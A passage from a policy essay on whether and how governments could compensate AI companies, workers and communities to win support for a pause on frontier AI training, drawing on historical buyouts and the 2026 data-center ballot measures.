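But Spain's mines were small and failing. They depended on state aid, and under EU rules uncompetitive mines that received it had to close by the end of 2018, so the unions and companies bargained more over how the mines would close than whether they would. AI workers and investors expect their industry to grow, so the same offer would probably win less support from them.

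### Owners, workers or regions?

The Spanish study did not test payments to owners, so it can't show that a euro for workers or towns wins more support than a euro for shareholders. The payments also serve different purposes. Money for a town may win votes there, but it won't stop a company from suing. Few people will vote for a government because it paid a power company, but the payment may end a lawsuit, as it did for Germany's nuclear operators.

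If a government mainly needs to win over voters, it should probably compensate workers and regions first. An AI pause would leave few places like the Spanish mining towns, because a finished data center employs few people. It would hurt some local budgets, though. Loudoun County, Virginia, for example, gets a large share of its tax revenue from data centers. The closest match to the miners may be the electricians and other construction workers who build the sites. They have strong unions, and a government could offer them work on power lines or housing for much less than buying out the chips would cost.

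AI researchers and engineers could also lose a lot, because many own shares in their employers. A payment based on the book value of hardware would cover little of that loss. Yet more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have signed the letter calling for a way to slow development, so some would support a pause without being paid.

### How strong are the incumbents?

AI companies have far more influence in Washington than in a small town. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Opponents can also stop a federal bill in committee, in either chamber, in negotiations between the chambers, or through a presidential veto. Tobacco regulation, for example, failed even though 78 senators voted for it.

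Falling share prices would give the companies another argument against a pause. McCluskey, the investor who estimated that a pause would cut US share prices by more than a quarter, thinks the losses would create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken it. On his blog, Bayesian Investor, he also says that he expects voters worried about their jobs to push hard for a strong pause, and that he can't predict what national security officials would want. If he is right, the companies could probably delay or weaken a pause, but they could not count on stopping it after a serious accident.

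A government does not have to win over every owner. Philip Morris supported the tobacco bill, while R.J. Reynolds opposed it. In AI, neoclouds that could not repay their loans might accept a buyout that Meta or xAI rejected. The industry would then find it harder to claim that a pause would ruin everyone. But the companies most willing to sell would probably be the least important to frontier training.

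### When money is not the main motive

Some people who control AI companies may want influence over the technology more than they want money. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has more than half of the votes, so he would largely decide whether the company fights or accepts the pause. If the government paid Meta $100 billion, his share would be about $13 billion, and he already has many times that amount.

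AI company leaders who believe that advanced AI will reshape the world may also think it matters greatly who builds it first. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their purpose is to make the technology go well for humanity. A leader who thinks a rival would handle it worse has a reason to refuse any sum offered for a pause.

Compensation other than money might appeal to such people. The government could guarantee that no competitor would overtake them during the pause, give them a role in setting the rules for restarting, or reserve a place for them in a joint research program. RWE dropped a lawsuit in return for the right to generate more nuclear power, so compensation of this kind can work. But promising today's leaders a privileged place in the future of AI would worry people who think those leaders already have too much power, and it could keep out safer newcomers.

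Compensation does not address another argument companies make, that China will take the lead if the United States slows down. Paying a company $50 billion would not make it any better able to stop a Chinese lab. Only a Chinese limit that American inspectors could check would address the argument.

British planters faced a similar problem after 1833, because they had to compete with sugar grown by enslaved people in Cuba and Brazil. The £20 million in compensation did not remove that competition, but until 1846 Britain also protected the planters' sales in Britain by charging much higher duties on foreign sugar. An AI agreement that left out a major country might need similar protection for companies in the member countries, such as a ban on selling services from foreign models trained above the limit.

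Offering companies money could help officials learn which objections are sincere. If a company says it opposes a pause only because of China, but drops its opposition when the government doubles the payment, money evidently mattered. If it turns down a payment that more than covers its losses and then supports an agreement that binds China, rivalry with China was probably the real obstacle. Companies would know officials were watching for this, so some would hold out for a higher payment.

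### Would owners trust the promise?

Owners who receive their money at the start don't have to trust a later government to pay them. Britain paid some slave owners in government bonds, which they could sell at once. Anson and Bennett traced £3.4 million of these bonds and found that the original recipients held almost none of them by 1844. American tobacco farmers were due ten yearly payments, but they could sell their contracts to a bank for a smaller lump sum.

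Paying owners at the start of a pause leaves them with a financial reason to lobby for its repeal, because they keep the payment even if the pause ends early. Suppose a two-year pause costs a company 20 a year. If the company receives 40 on the first day and gets the pause repealed after one year, it keeps the 40 and earns another 20 from its business. If it instead receives 20 at the end of each year of the pause, repeal after one year would let it earn 20 but cost it the second payment, so it would have no financial reason to campaign for or against repeal.

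Yearly payments are safer for the public but easier for a new government to cancel. But in Alberta, voters removed the government that had made the coal deal in a 2019 election, and the new one abolished the carbon tax on households but kept paying the power companies. The province had signed contracts, and breaking them would have frightened other investors. An AI pause could also use contracts, with the money held in a separate fund that Congress could not easily spend on something else.

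Companies might still worry that the pause would outlast the payments. A government could promise two years of compensation and then extend the pause without paying more. The contract would therefore need to set the rate of compensation for any extension in advance. Otherwise, a company that expected a long pause would assume the payments would cover only a small part of its loss, and would keep opposing the pause.

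### The votes against data centers

Voters backed limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, often by large margins. Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, voted 79% to 21% to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. In Hubbard, Ohio, a ban won 76% of the vote, and the mayor said a proposed 300-megawatt project would not go ahead (Gioino 2026, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*).

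Many of the measures set conditions instead of stopping construction. In Perry, Ohio, 87% voted to require large developers seeking tax breaks to meet noise limits and provide financial guarantees. Grove City voted 55% to 45% to require a public vote on projects above a certain size, such as those using more than 20 megawatts. Gioino reports that more than 70% of Americans in one poll would oppose a data center near them, mostly because of rising electricity prices.

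Two days after the vote, OpenAI published promises to communities near the campuses it owns and runs. It said it would pay the full cost of the campuses' electricity and of the equipment needed to supply it, and would provide financial guarantees before major spending began so that other customers would not pay if a project failed. Each campus would have its own agreement with residents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026). OpenAI told Gioino that it had been working on the plan for months and was already doing some of these things, so the vote may have affected the timing more than the content.

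Developers' offers of cash can backfire. In October 2026 President Trump said that data centers should pay local people to win their support, but residents had already called an earlier offer of $10,000 a bribe (Collins, 2026, *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side*).

These voters wanted companies to pay communities, but a buyout would use public money to pay companies. Many of them might support a limit on AI and still resent paying the owners to accept it. Some House Democrats had proposed a resolution against AI bailouts, and opponents would have good reason to call a buyout a bailout.

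The ballot measures are weak evidence of public support for a pause, because people were voting on power bills, noise and water in their own towns, not on dangerous AI or compensation. A poll could test whether compensation affects support by describing the same pause to several groups of voters and changing only who was paid and who provided the money. Support might be higher if the industry paid, as cigarette makers did for the tobacco buyout. Charging the companies that kept operating would also let politicians truthfully say that households were not paying to compensate companies like Amazon.

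### Should people be paid to stop creating a danger?

Many people would think it wrong to pay an AI company to stop doing something dangerous. Environmental law often makes the polluter pay, and a factory that poisons a river normally has to clean it up. If frontier training puts the public at risk, a company that profits from it has no better claim to compensation than the factory. Compensation could also reward the most reckless companies, since the payments would be largest for those that had built the most.

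The usual reply is that the owners followed the rules, often with official encouragement, so they should not bear the whole cost. This reply is strongest where the state made a specific promise, as Germany did to its nuclear operators.

The fairness case for compensation is weaker for the leading AI labs, which have themselves warned of the danger. A landlord who leased a building to a cloud company, or a retired teacher whose pension fund bought the company's bonds, has a better case. A government that cared only about fairness might therefore compensate some lenders and landlords and pay the labs nothing.

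Others argue that the danger is too urgent to rule out payment because it is unfair. Suppose that paying $320 billion would start a two-year pause a year earlier, and that the extra year of unrestricted training carried a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. If the pause removed that risk, the payment would prevent an expected loss of $1 trillion. Payment would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above about 0.3%, even if the facility owners deserved none of the money. Some opponents of slavery made a similar choice in 1833. They hated paying slave owners but accepted it because every year of delay would have kept hundreds of thousands of people enslaved.

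The argument from urgency holds only if the payment makes the pause happen sooner. If the companies would have lost the vote anyway, the public would have given them $320 billion for nothing. Offering payment also gives companies a reason to hold out, because a desperate government will pay more as the danger grows.

A government could pay first and recover the money later through a tax on AI profits once development resumed. This would meet part of the fairness objection without delaying the pause. But a company that expected the tax would count it as part of its loss, so the payment would do less to win its consent. Fairness and feasibility also conflict in the choice of whom to pay, because the lenders and landlords with the best moral claims have much less power to stop a pause than the labs and hyperscalers, whose claims are weaker.
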